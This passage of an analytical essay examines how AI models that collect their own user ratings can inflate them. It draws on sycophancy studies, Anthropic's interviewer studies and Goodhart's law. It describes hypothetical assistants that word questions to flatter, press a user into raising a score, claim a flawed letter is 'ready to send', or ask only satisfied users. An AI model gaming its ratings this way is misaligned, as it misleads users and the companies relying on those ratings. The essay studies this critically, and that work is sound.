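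Anthropic also raises the possibility of social desirability bias. In the first test, 65 per cent of participants said AI mainly collaborated with them in their work, and the rest said it mainly did tasks for them. In the company's data on actual Claude conversations, 47 per cent of tasks looked collaborative. People may have preferred to present themselves as collaborators, but they may also have used other products or edited Claude's work after the chat. One figure counts people and the other counts tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much people misreported their use.

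Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, object that Anthropic has not disclosed the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions in the larger study. Without them, outsiders can't check whether the instructions encouraged leading questions. They also argue that good interviewers reflect on how their own background affects what people tell them or hold back, and that an AI system cannot do this. The second objection is less serious for ratings, because the human researchers could do much of that reflection themselves if they published the instructions and transcripts.

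### Wording the question

Suppose Ana thinks the assistant's help with her letter deserves a 3. When a form asks, "How useful was the help?", she chooses 3. When the assistant asks, "I loved working on this with you! How many stars do I get?", she types 4. The enthusiasm suggests that a high score would be welcome, and the word "I" makes a low one feel like a snub.

The assistant could also get a higher rating even if Ana answers honestly. Suppose it asks, "How clear was the letter I wrote?" The letter left out the notice period, but it was perfectly clear, so she gives it a 5. If the company stores this as her rating of the help, the rating is two points too high. An assistant that bases its questions on the conversation might ask each user about whatever went well, and the average would then combine answers to different questions.

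Something similar may have happened in Anthropic's larger study. Anthropic reports that 81 per cent of people said yes when asked, "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?" But in both published transcripts, Claude asked for "a time you've worked with AI that felt like a step toward that vision". This wording presupposes such an experience, much like the default question in Anthropic's survey for employers. Two transcripts can't show how many people got the second wording, or how much it raised the 81 per cent.

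The interview also asked about hopes before concerns, which Anthropic acknowledges may have led people to dwell on the positive. It argues that question order can't explain everything, because the link between particular hopes and the matching fears was much stronger for some topics than for others. That is a reasonable defence of its findings about how hopes and fears go together, but starting with hopes may still have made the answers more positive overall.

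Polite wording can put people off. In *Exploring How Politeness Impacts the User Experience of Chatbots*, Bowman, Cooney and colleagues (2024) asked 39 young adults to record their mood with three chatbots. One said, "Rate your mood on a scale of 1-5." Another began "Sorry to bother you, but would you mind", and a third greeted them warmly and said it would "love to know" their mood. Many participants found the warm chatbot caring and supportive, but it made some distrustful. Participants felt that the second chatbot apologized too much, and some found it condescending.

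The participants logged moods for invented situations, such as a relaxed day watching television, so the study can't show whether a polite question makes people report a better mood. They also rated the chatbots on a separate form, so the differences in ratings show what people thought of each chatbot, but not whether they would have been kinder if the chatbot had asked for its own rating.

The effect of politeness may also depend on how well the help went. Bowman and colleagues describe an earlier driving simulation in which a polite assistant improved the experience when everything worked but worsened it when something failed. If that applies to ratings, a polite request for a rating might raise scores after good help and lower them after bad help.

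### Reacting to the answer

Now suppose the assistant asks a neutral question and Ana answers 3. A form would accept that answer, but the assistant replies, "I'm sorry I let you down. Would you still say 3, now that the letter is ready to send?" Ana doesn't want to discuss it, so she writes, "OK, call it a 4." If the software keeps only the last number, the company has no record of her first answer.

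The assistant's reaction to one answer can also influence the next. If an assistant responds to a compliment with "That means so much!" and to a complaint with "Noted", users will quickly learn that praise makes the conversation more pleasant.

Claude was warm about nearly everything in the published interviews. It called the app developer's answers "a really thoughtful distinction" and "beautifully articulated", and found "a profound insight" in his remark that talking to a language model is more like talking to yourself. When the other participant accused Anthropic of hubris, Claude said it appreciated the directness.

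Praise for every answer gives little hint of which opinion is welcome, but it might still make people like the interviewer or feel they owe it something, which would make it harder to rate it low. Neither transcript shows whether this happens, since Claude didn't ask either person to rate it. The developer wrote that the interview felt no different from chatting with Claude, so at least one participant made little distinction between the interviewer and the product.

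### Following up or letting a complaint drop

Suppose Ana comments on the help before the assistant asks for a score. She writes, "It was okay, but I had to look up the notice period." The assistant replies, "Glad it was okay! Which part saved you the most time?" Ana names the opening paragraph, and the assistant then asks for a score. She still thinks the help deserves a 3, but a 3 would seem odd right after praising it, so she gives a 4. If the assistant had asked about the notice period instead, she would have explained what was missing and given a 3.

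The same ability to follow up can draw out complaints that a thumbs button would miss. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,243 people to different ways of answering questions about immigration and tariffs. Some only chose an answer on a seven-point scale. Others also answered a fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?", or were interviewed by an AI system instructed to ask at most three follow-up questions.

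People wrote more than twice as much for the AI interviewer as for the fixed question. On average, they also gave 0.75 more reasons for their views on immigration and 0.63 more for their views on tariffs. If the same holds for product feedback, a user who would otherwise only press thumbs-down might list several specific faults in an interview. However, these people were explaining political opinions and had no reason to spare the interviewer's feelings.

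The published transcripts contain criticism that a button could not have captured. A visual effects artist told Claude that clients were using AI tools for the small projects that used to pay his bills, and that he was going to leave the profession. The app developer described a chatbot that had encouraged him to keep "spiraling" when he was ill and stressed, which left him in a bad state for days. He raised this, his most serious complaint, only because Claude ended by asking whether there was anything else. Both men chose to publish their interviews, so their frankness may not be typical.

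Participants in the first test also criticised AI. Trust and reliability were the main barrier to using it in 79 per cent of the interviews with scientists, and one chemical engineer complained that AI panders to its users. A fact-checker who had heard a colleague express hatred of AI reported telling nobody at work about using it, but told Claude. These participants were criticising AI in general or admitting something about themselves, which may be easier than telling Claude that its own help was poor.

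Follow-up questions can also bring out praise. The visual effects artist didn't mention AI when he described starting a forgotten job on his workstation from a plane. When Claude asked what role AI had played, he said he had forgotten to mention that Claude Code had found the file and started the job. The correction seems genuine, and it made his account more complete. But an interviewer that regularly asked whether people had left out AI's contributions, and never whether they had left out its faults, would produce an overly favourable picture even if every answer was true.

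How an AI interviewer follows up depends partly on its instructions. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) compares writing these instructions, and giving the model examples to imitate, with training a human interviewer. A company could tell its assistant to pursue every complaint or to keep the conversation positive. But instructions don't give complete control. Austin and colleagues' interviewer sometimes exceeded its limit of three follow-up questions.

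An interview can also change what people think. In the experiment by Austin and colleagues, people who discussed immigration with the AI before choosing an answer on the scale were 0.35 points more favourable to legal status for undocumented immigrants. Discussing tariffs had no such effect. The people who had the discussion first also read a sentence telling them they had "thought it through", which may have contributed to the shift on immigration.

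Other participants answered first, talked to the AI, and answered again later. The share who changed their answer was 13 percentage points higher on immigration and 8 points higher on tariffs than among people who got no follow-up question. The fixed question raised the share by only 6 and 3 points. An assistant that questions users closely about its help might change their opinion of it, for better or worse, before it asks for a score.

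In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned university students to an AI or a human interviewer and used identical questions on politics. The AI interviews produced data of comparable quality, although the study was small. This suggests that AI interviewers can conduct ordinary interviews, but politics is again a topic on which a frank answer does not insult the interviewer.

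### Turning words into a score

Finally, suppose Ana never gives a number. She writes, "Fine, thanks! I had to look up the notice period myself, though." The assistant summarises this as "satisfied, 4 out of 5". Ana reported her opinion accurately, but the assistant introduced an error when it turned her comment into a score.

The earlier notation needs one more term for this. Let *m* be the score the company records and *r* the score Ana would give to her own words. If *o* is her opinion, then

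*m* − *o* = (*m* − *r*) + (*r* − *o*).

The first term on the right is coding error and the second is report distortion. In this example *m* is 4 and both *r* and *o* are 3, so coding error accounts for the whole extra point.

People can soften criticism in written comments without changing their verdict, but whoever summarises the comments can mistake the softening for satisfaction. At the end of the survey by Austin and colleagues, 126 people criticised the AI interviewer, and 47 of them also said something positive. The researchers report six positive comments for every negative one. With 470 positive comments, that ratio fits if the 47 mixed comments aren't counted as negative. Counting them as negative lowers it to less than four to one. The researchers coded the comments by hand, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

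A language model can also misjudge how common a complaint is. Austin and colleagues had one summarise the reasons people gave for letting undocumented immigrants stay. In one summary, the model rated concern for families as highly prevalent, although only 13.5 per cent of people had mentioned it, and the lack of a criminal record as only moderately prevalent, although 48.6 per cent had. When the model labelled comments one at a time, the researchers checked 300 labels and found only 4 clearly wrong and another 16 doubtful. Counting those labels would therefore have been much safer than relying on the model's summary.

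In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude read people's free-text interview answers and rated how much more productive AI had made each person, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.1, which Anthropic describes as "substantially more productive". The interviewer hadn't asked directly for many of the details Claude extracted, and 42 per cent of people gave no clear indication of their productivity.

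On this scale, 1 means less productive, 2 means no change, and 3 to 7 mean a gain. A reader who assumes 4 is neutral, as on many seven-point scales, will misread the average. If the average leaves out the missing 42 per cent, and AI made no difference to any of them, the average for everyone would be 0.58 × 5.1 + 0.42 × 2, or about 3.8. This is an extreme assumption, since many of them may have gained without mentioning it. Anthropic says that surveys with direct questions should confirm the findings.

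### Who asked for the 97.6 per cent

After the 1,250 interviews in the first test, Anthropic asked participants to rate their satisfaction with the conversation from 1 to 7. It reports that 97.6 per cent gave a 5 or higher and 49.6 per cent gave a 7, and that 99.12 per cent said they would recommend this kind of interview to others.

Anthropic writes that "we surveyed participants" but doesn't say whether Claude asked the survey questions in the chat or participants answered them on a separate form. If Claude asked them, it was collecting its own ratings, and politeness towards the interviewer could have raised them. Claude doesn't ask about satisfaction in the two transcripts from the later study, which is weak evidence that Anthropic used a form in the first test as well.

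Refusals to answer probably didn't raise the figures. The percentages correspond exactly to 1,220, 620 and 1,239 people out of 1,250, so everyone interviewed seems to have answered. But people who disliked the interview may have abandoned it, and crowdworkers may prefer not to complain to whoever gives them work.

Anthropic had no comparison group, so it is also hard to say whether 97.6 per cent is high. Paid participants might be nearly as satisfied with a plain form. In the experiment by Austin and colleagues, people who had talked to the AI rated their satisfaction with the survey only 0.06 points lower on average on a seven-point scale (interval −0.11 to 0.02). The AI interviews took about twice as long as the shortest version for the same $3, so people may have enjoyed them enough to make up for the extra time.

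None of these studies tested whether people rate an AI interviewer more generously when the interviewer itself asks for the rating. Austin and colleagues asked about satisfaction with the whole survey, Bowman and colleagues used a separate form, and Wuttke and colleagues varied whether the interviewer was human.

The issue will matter more as the interviews turn to Claude. In March 2026 Anthropic announced that its next Anthropic Interviewer study would ask a small group of users whether Claude was making their lives better, so users whose lives it had made worse would have to tell Claude that.

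## What the assistant does before it asks

By the time a survey appears, the assistant has spent the chat explaining, agreeing, apologising and perhaps congratulating the user. This can affect the rating even if the survey question is neutral and the company records every answer accurately. The conversation can change the user's opinion *o*, the gap between *o* and the rating *r*, or which users give a rating.

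There is more direct evidence on language models here than for politeness, because several research teams have varied how a model behaves, or how it is described, and then asked people what they thought of it. In the best-documented of these experiments, people gave their ratings on a separate questionnaire rather than to the model, so the results provide more evidence about opinion change than about report distortion.

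### Expectations

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a description of a model before using it affects how people rate it. They recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific and gave each person one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Each person first saw a landing page with a model's name, its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of the participants, a better model from the same company for another third, and a worse one for the rest.

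Participants then did three tasks with the model. They tried to reproduce a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases to fit sets of initials. The best entry in each task won $10. Before and after the session, participants rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on a scale from 1 to 5 and its intelligence on a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings before use were:

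| Model described on the page | Usefulness and ease of use | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the real one | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| The real one | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Worse than the real one | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The top and bottom rows differ by *d* = 0.43 for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. Most of the gap in intelligence comes from people who read about a worse model. Compared with an accurate description, exaggeration raised ratings by 0.24 standard deviations for usefulness and 0.12 for intelligence, and neither difference was significant. But with 54 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.54 or more.

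According to one sentence in the paper, the first questionnaire came before the landing page, which would mean the page could not have caused these differences. That sentence is probably a mistake, because the rest of the paper treats the ratings as reactions to the page, and a gap in intelligence ratings this large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand experiments.

After the tasks, people who had read about a worse model rated theirs higher than before, and people who had read about a better one rated theirs lower. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not close. They give no figure for the remaining gap and no test of whether it differed from zero, although the paper's title depends on it. The groups had also used different models. The best model in a family could not be presented as a better one, so two-thirds of the "better" group used the weakest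 models and none used the strongest, while the reverse was true of the "worse" group. Part of the narrowing may therefore reflect real differences in quality. If the "better" group still gave higher ratings despite using weaker models, the effect of the description would be more impressive.

GPT-5 graded the work people submitted. The grades rose with the capability of the model (a coefficient of 0.44), but the description had no significant effect on them (0.14). Changes in people's impressions were not significantly related to their grades, with standardised coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence. Impressions improved much more among people who felt that the model had met or exceeded their expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and among those who had become more confident of doing the tasks with it (0.47 and 0.36).

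Quality may still affect ratings. GPT-5's grades correlated at only 0.30 with the average grade from human judges, who agreed with each other no better, and a measure this noisy will hide much of any real relationship. The same people also reported both their impressions and whether the model had met their expectations, so a generally contented person would score high on both.

The description also affected how people worked. In the task with initials, people who expected a better model sent more, shorter messages, and their final phrases were closer to the model's wording (0.32 compared with 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). Those who expected a worse model contributed more ideas of their own. So the two groups may have rated rather different conversations.

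In this experiment a landing page set participants' expectations, and the model did nothing to raise or lower them. An assistant could do something similar in its first reply, by telling Ana that it specialises in cancellation letters or by warning her that it often misses contract terms. It could tailor the claim to her request and repeat it later, which a web page can't do, but she might discount a boast because the assistant was talking about itself.

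If the promise works, it probably does so by changing people's opinions. Participants had no reason to be polite to a landing page, and the model never asked them for a rating. Their answers may still differ somewhat from their opinions, because they had to pass a short test on the page's contents and may have repeated what they had just read.

An assistant that promises more doesn't always get higher ratings. On the task with initials, people rated the model on a scale from 1 (fell short of their expectations) to 3 (exceeded them). Those who had read about a worse model gave an average of 2.37, compared with 2.06 for those who had read about a better model. If a company asks, "Did the assistant meet your expectations?", an assistant that promises little will have an advantage, but a question about how intelligent it seems may favour one that boasts.

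### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy means agreeing with users too much or flattering them. Research on it began with much simpler machines than language models. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, insincere praise or neutral feedback. People who received insincere praise knew it had nothing to do with how well they had done, but they still liked the computer more than those who received neutral feedback did, and they rated the interaction and their own performance more highly. Insincere praise had a similar effect to sincere praise.

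The experiment had only about 14 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only a very large effect, and it probably exaggerates the effect of flattery. In a later experiment, reported in *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes* (Eun-Ju Lee, 2008), people played a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. Praise improved ratings of the computer only among women, and only when it appeared as text with a cartoon character rather than as speech. Praise also made players more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less likely to follow its suggestions. A flattered user may therefore give a better rating but trust the answers less.

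Language models can flatter people more convincingly because they can take the user's side in a particular argument. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues.

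People rated the quality of the agreeable version's responses 0.46 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7 (interval 0.27 to 0.66). They also trusted it more and were 0.61 points more willing to use it again for similar questions. Judging by the width of the interval, the standard deviation is about 1.4, which makes the difference in quality ratings roughly *d* = 0.33. By the earlier conversion, an effect of that size would raise a 70 per cent share of thumbs-up ratings to about 80 per cent. In two further experiments, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply. The differences were larger, at 0.64 and 0.90 points.

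One of these experiments also varied the tone of the reply. A warm, informal reply did not get significantly higher quality ratings than a neutral, machine-like one. Participants did give higher ratings when they were told they were right. Training an assistant to sound less gushing might therefore leave most of the rating inflation in place.

In the other experiment, the reply was labeled as coming from either an AI system or another person. People rated the same text 0.64 points higher in quality when they thought a person had written it, but the agreeable reply did better with either label. The effect of agreement therefore doesn't seem to depend on people believing that another person agrees with them.

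Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeing model with a disapproving one. They explain that they had no neutral version because people often took neutral responses as approval. The experiment therefore can't show whether agreement raises ratings or disapproval lowers them, relative to an ordinary assistant.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed their opinions with an AI that used an ordinary style, an objective style or one of two sycophantic styles, then rated it on five-point scales. They rated the objective style lower than the other three for both respect and satisfaction. Its average for respect was 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the more sycophantic of the two sycophantic styles. Extra flattery did not raise satisfaction above the level for the ordinary style, which had the highest average at 4.41, compared with 3.76 for the objective style.

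How to read this depends on how sycophantic ordinary assistants already are. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models in 2025 and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Their agreeable version of GPT-4o endorsed users about as often as the leading commercial models. If this is typical, ordinary ratings are already inflated, and the penalty for objectivity shows how much a company would lose by removing the inflation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) suggests otherwise. It used a language model to grade conversations for flattery and agreement, and found that chatbots instructed to be more sycophantic scored higher than every ordinary model. It also found no substantial increase in sycophancy over time. The two studies measured different things, since Cheng and colleagues counted endorsements of users' actions, often in disputes where the user was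 in the wrong.

People who talk to an agreeable model seem to believe it is good, which suggests that their opinions have changed. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the agreeable version "fair" and "honest", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the disapproving version. Rathje, Ye and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that participants tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. The third experiment separated validation from one-sided facts. Validation made the conversations enjoyable, while one-sided facts did more to make people's views extreme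 and certain.

People may be drawn to sycophantic chatbots partly because they feel understood. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who used a neutral chatbot rated it 0.56 points lower than the people in their lives on how understood they felt. With a sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points (*d* = 0.25 for the difference).

People can recognise sycophancy when a question draws their attention to it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as much more sycophantic than restrained ones (*d* = 2.32). They noticed uncritical agreement (*d* = 2.17) far more than excitement (*d* = 0.46). A user who sees only "How helpful was this?" isn't prompted to think about sycophancy, and may take agreement as a sign that the advice was sound.

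Flattery could also cause report distortion. If the assistant has just praised Ana's clear thinking and then asks for a star rating, giving a low one may feel ungrateful, even if the praise did not change her opinion of the letter. None of these experiments had the flattering model collect its own ratings from one group and a form collect them from another, so they can't show how much this distortion would raise ratings.

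Disagreement might also affect who gives a rating. An assistant that tells users they are wrong may lose some of them before it can ask, and those who stay will be the ones who minded least, which would raise the blunter assistant's average rating. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people exchanged about as many messages with the objective style (3.57 on average) as with the most sycophantic one (3.28), so there is no sign that disagreement drove them away. But these people had a study to complete, and other users may be less patient.

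### The end of the conversation

According to the peak-end rule, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues developed in the 1990s, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and much less by how long it lasted. In one of their experiments, people put a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another half-minute while the water became slightly less cold. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some more.

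A simple version of the rule takes the average of the peak and the end:

remembered score = (peak + end) / 2.

Suppose Ana's satisfaction during five turns of a chat is 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2. The average is 2.8, and the peak-end rule predicts a remembered score of (4 + 2) / 2 = 3. The assistant then adds a warm closing turn that doesn't improve the letter, and her satisfaction during that turn is 4. The average rises only to 3.0, but the predicted score rises to (4 + 4) / 2 = 4.

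That would be opinion change, since Ana remembers the chat as better than it was. But the rule may not apply well to short chats. Ana still has the conversation on her screen, and the letter matters more to her than how she felt while the assistant was writing it. The rule is more likely to apply to a long programming session, where the user can't easily recall every failed attempt afterward.

A closing summary can affect the rating that follows it. Suppose the assistant writes, "We've clarified your reasons for leaving, set the right tone and produced a letter that's ready to send." The first two claims may be true and may remind Ana of work she had forgotten. If that work was useful, the reminder makes her rating more accurate. But the summary leaves out the notice period, and "ready to send" is false. If she believes the letter is ready, the result is opinion change. If she doesn't, a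 rating of 3 would contradict the assistant, and she may give a 4 to avoid an argument, which is report distortion.

In the politeness experiments of the 1990s, every participant heard the computer praise its own teaching, so the results can't show how much the praise raised the ratings. To test this, the computer would need to praise its teaching to some participants, give others a neutral ending, and ask both groups for ratings.

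An assistant can also have users write the favourable summary themselves. If it first asks "What went well today?", Ana has to recall successes, which are then fresh in her mind when she chooses a score. She may sincerely think better of the help. She may also feel that a low score would contradict what she has just written.

Evidence from shops and software firms suggests that asking people what went well can do more than make their answers inconsistent or polite. Bone, Lemon and colleagues reported in 2017 that customers spent more after a survey that began with this question than after one that did not. Politeness might lead a customer to exaggerate on a survey, but it is less likely to keep them buying. The researchers measured spending rather than ratings, so we can't tell from their study how many points the question adds to a score.

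### Choosing the moment

An assistant can raise its average rating by choosing when to ask, without changing anyone's opinion or answer. Suppose that 70 of 100 users are satisfied, everyone gets the same request, and all who answer do so honestly. If 10 per cent of the satisfied users and 5 per cent of the others answer, the company will hear on average from 7 satisfied users and 1.5 others, which gives a measured satisfaction rate of 7 / 8.5, or 82 per cent.

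Now suppose the assistant asks only after a user types "thank you". Say that 40 per cent of satisfied users do this and 10 per cent of the others, who may be polite or may simply want to end the chat. With 2,000 users, of whom 1,400 are satisfied, the results are:

| Who gets the request | Who answers | Satisfied answers | Other answers | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Everyone | 1,400 | 600 | 70% |
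| Everyone | 10% of satisfied users, 5% of others | 140 | 30 | 82% |
| Users who say thank you | 10% of satisfied users, 5% of others | 56 | 3 | 95% |
| Users who say thank you | Everyone who gets it | 560 | 60 | 90% |

The last row shows that a high response rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. Even if everyone who got the request answered, the company would measure 90 per cent, because most dissatisfied users never got it. The response rate can also rise as the measurement gets worse. It was 8.5 per cent in the second row, where 170 of 2,000 users answered, and 9.5 per cent in the third, where 59 of the 620 users who got the request answered.

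The calculation is easier with odds, the number of satisfied users divided by the number of others:

measured odds = true odds × (asking rate for satisfied users / asking rate for others) × (answering rate for satisfied users / answering rate for others).

The true odds of satisfaction are 70 / 30, or 2.33. Satisfied users are four times as likely to get the request and twice as likely to answer it, so the measured odds are 2.33 × 4 × 2 = 18.7, which is a share of 95 per cent. Only the ratios between the two groups' rates matter, so doubling the response rates from 10 and 5 per cent to 20 and 10 would give the company twice as many answers with the same error.

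This error may not cancel out when a company compares two versions of an assistant. Suppose another version is equally good but prompts more polite replies, so that 60 per cent of satisfied users and 30 per cent of the others say thank you. Satisfied users are then only twice as likely as the others to get the request. The measured share falls to 90 per cent, and the company might wrongly conclude that the new version is worse. If the new version instead draws thanks mainly from satisfied users, it will look better even though its quality is the same.

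Asking for a rating only after the user says thanks can also distort what the user reports, because someone who has just typed "Thanks, that's great!" may find it awkward to give 3 out of 5.

Timing also affects what users know about the help when they rate it. If the assistant asks as soon as it has written the letter, Ana may sincerely rate it a 4 because she hasn't yet noticed that the notice period is missing. A day later she would give it a 3. If *q* is the score the letter earns once she has tried to use it, the extra point belongs to the term *o* − *q*. That term also includes opinion change, but here the extra point arises only because she rated the letter too early. An early request can also make a rating too low, for instance when a user doubts a correct answer and only later finds that it works.

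A fixed rule, such as asking after every tenth chat, would not let the assistant choose when to ask. An assistant that can choose could favor happy users without being told to. A rule to ask "when the task is complete" could have much the same effect, because failed chats often end without a clear completion.

### Good service and inflated ratings

A company could object that much of this is good service. People like courteous staff, a clear summary helps users remember what to do next, and a professional who waits for a suitable moment to ask for feedback is being considerate. Removing everything that raises an assistant's ratings would make the assistant worse.

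The objection holds for many features, but not for selection. Asking only satisfied users doesn't benefit the users who are never asked. If asking after a failure would be rude, the company can word the question more tactfully or ask later, and still include those users in the measurement.

For the other features, the company can randomly give some users the feature and withhold it from others, and check whether users benefit in any way apart from giving a higher rating in the chat. Suppose it tries three endings for Ana's kind of letter. It records the rating in the chat, checks whether users sent a letter with the correct notice period, and a month later sends everyone a form that doesn't come from the assistant. With invented numbers, and assuming for simplicity that everyone answers, the results might be:

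| How the chat ends | Rating in the chat | Letters sent with the correct notice period | Rating a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 3.3 | 40% | 3.0 |
| "Your letter is ready to send!" | 3.9 | 40% | 2.9 |
| "Before you send it, check the notice period in your contract." | 3.5 | 80% | 3.6 |

The cheerful ending raises the immediate rating most but leaves users no better off, so its extra 0.6 points are inflation. The reminder adds only 0.2 points in the chat, but those points reflect better service, because many more users send a correct letter and they still appreciate the help a month later. A company that looked only at ratings in the chat would choose the cheerful ending over the more useful reminder.

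The landing pages in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues did not pass a test of this kind, because they changed first impressions of the model but made no clear difference to the work people produced with it. Telling users about a feature and seeing whether they still reward it would be a less reliable test, since the praise in *Silicon sycophants* worked even on participants who knew it was insincere.

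The later rating isn't enough by itself, because opinion change can last. If an assistant wrongly assures a user that a quarrel was the other person's fault, the user may be just as grateful a month later. The test therefore also needs an outcome that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, but personal advice often has no such outcome that everyone would accept. In the live chats studied by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to the agreeable version were more convinced that they were right (by 1.03 points out of 7) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by 0.49 points). This is a bad outcome if they were in the wrong, but the researchers had only each person's own account of the conflict. In the imagined disputes, the researchers could at least compare the model's advice with the judgement of an online community, which had found the person at fault.

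Courtesy may also have value even when it doesn't change the outcome. Like gratitude, it belongs in a rating of how the user felt about the chat, but not in a rating of how useful the letter was.

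## What happens when ratings are used to train or select the assistant

Inflated ratings give a company too high an opinion of its assistant. If the company uses those ratings to decide which version to release or to train the next one, the inflation also changes the assistant.

Inflation that raises every version's ratings equally does not affect a comparison between versions, but differences in inflation do. A company that tests many versions and keeps the one with the highest ratings will therefore tend to pick one that is good at earning ratings as well as at helping.

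### Picking the best of 100

Let *Q* be the average score that a version's help deserves, and let *I* be its inflation, meaning everything else that moves its average rating: report distortion, opinion change, selection and coding error. The version's average rating is then

*R* = *Q* + *I*.

Suppose *Q* and *I* both follow bell curves across versions, with standard deviations σ_Q and σ_I. Assume they are also independent, so a version's quality doesn't help predict how much it inflates its ratings. The variance of *R* is then σ_Q² + σ_I².

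For bell curves, the best estimate of *Q* from *R* is a straight line, and its slope is the covariance of *Q* and *R* divided by the variance of *R*. Because *I* is independent of *Q*, that covariance is simply σ_Q². So if a version's rating is above the average for all versions, the expected share of its lead that comes from inflation is

σ_I² / (σ_Q² + σ_I²),

and the rest is quality. The average level of inflation has dropped out, which is why a constant error is harmless.

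*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the same formula for a score that equals the true goal plus independent noise. It calls the effect "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people try to maximise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the effect with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Height is correlated with ability, but the tallest candidates probably don't exceed the others in ability by as much as they do in height.

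The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If σ_Q is 0.20 points and σ_I is 0.10, the standard deviation of the ratings is √(0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.224. The top-rated version is therefore rated 2.51 × 0.224 = 0.56 points above the average version. Inflation accounts for a fifth of that gap (0.01 / 0.05).

| σ_Q | σ_I | Winner's lead in rating | Part that is quality | Part that is inflation |
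|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The increase in ratings gets larger from the first row to the last, while the actual improvement in quality gets smaller.

If the company has only ratings, picking the top-rated version is still its best option, because under these assumptions a higher rating always means higher expected quality. But it would be wrong to treat the whole 0.71 as quality. *Embedded Agency* suggests that this kind of error is the easiest to correct, by discounting the score with Bayes' rule. The size of the discount depends on σ_I, though, which the company can't learn from the ratings.

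Running the test again doesn't remove the inflation either. If the winner came top partly because a few generous users happened to get it, its score will fall in a second test with new users. But a version that flattered the first group of users will flatter the second too, so its score will stay inflated.

### Why control over the conversation matters

If a company asks every user the same fixed question at a random time, one version of the assistant can inflate its ratings more than another only through what it does in the chat, such as how much it praises the user. If the assistant also runs the survey, inflation can also differ between versions because of how they word the request, when they make it and how they turn the user's comments into a score.

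Independent sources of variation add up by their variances. If each of these four sources has a standard deviation of 0.10, then

σ_I = √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.20.

These numbers are invented, but they show how having the assistant run the survey could move a company from the second row of the table to the third, raising inflation's share of the winner's lead from a fifth to a half. The sources of inflation may not be independent, since a version that flatters users during the chat will probably also ask for its rating warmly. If all four sources rose and fell together, σ_I would be 0.40 and inflation would make up 80 per cent of the lead.

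### When better versions inflate more, or less

Quality and rating inflation may well be connected. A more capable model might both give better help and judge more accurately when a user is in a good mood. But a version that corrects users' mistakes may help them more while pleasing them less.

If *ρ* is the correlation between *Q* and *I*, their covariance is *c* = *ρ* × σ_Q × σ_I, and inflation's share of the lead becomes

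(σ_I² + *c*) / (σ_Q² + σ_I² + 2*c*).

When both standard deviations are 0.20, quality accounts for half of the rating gain whatever the correlation, but the size of the gain changes. At *ρ* = 0.5, the highest-rated of 100 versions is expected to score 0.87 points above the average, with 0.43 points of that lead due to quality. At *ρ* = −0.5, the expected lead is 0.50 points, with 0.25 due to quality.

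A negative correlation can also make the winner worse than the average version. This happens when *ρ* is below −σ_Q / σ_I, which is possible only if versions differ more in inflation than in quality. If σ_Q is 0.10, σ_I is 0.20 and *ρ* is −0.7, the winner's rating is 0.37 points above average but its quality is 0.07 points below.

Even these formulas assume bell curves and a relationship that stays the same however high the ratings go. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the true score did not always rise with the score being maximised, so simple independent noise can't have been the whole problem. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence. In what it calls the strong case, pushing the measure towards its maximum drives the goal towards its minimum. It recommends watching the goal itself as the measure rises,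 because checking that the two are still correlated is only a first test. For an assistant, this means checking whether the highest-rated versions help people more.

### From picking versions to training them

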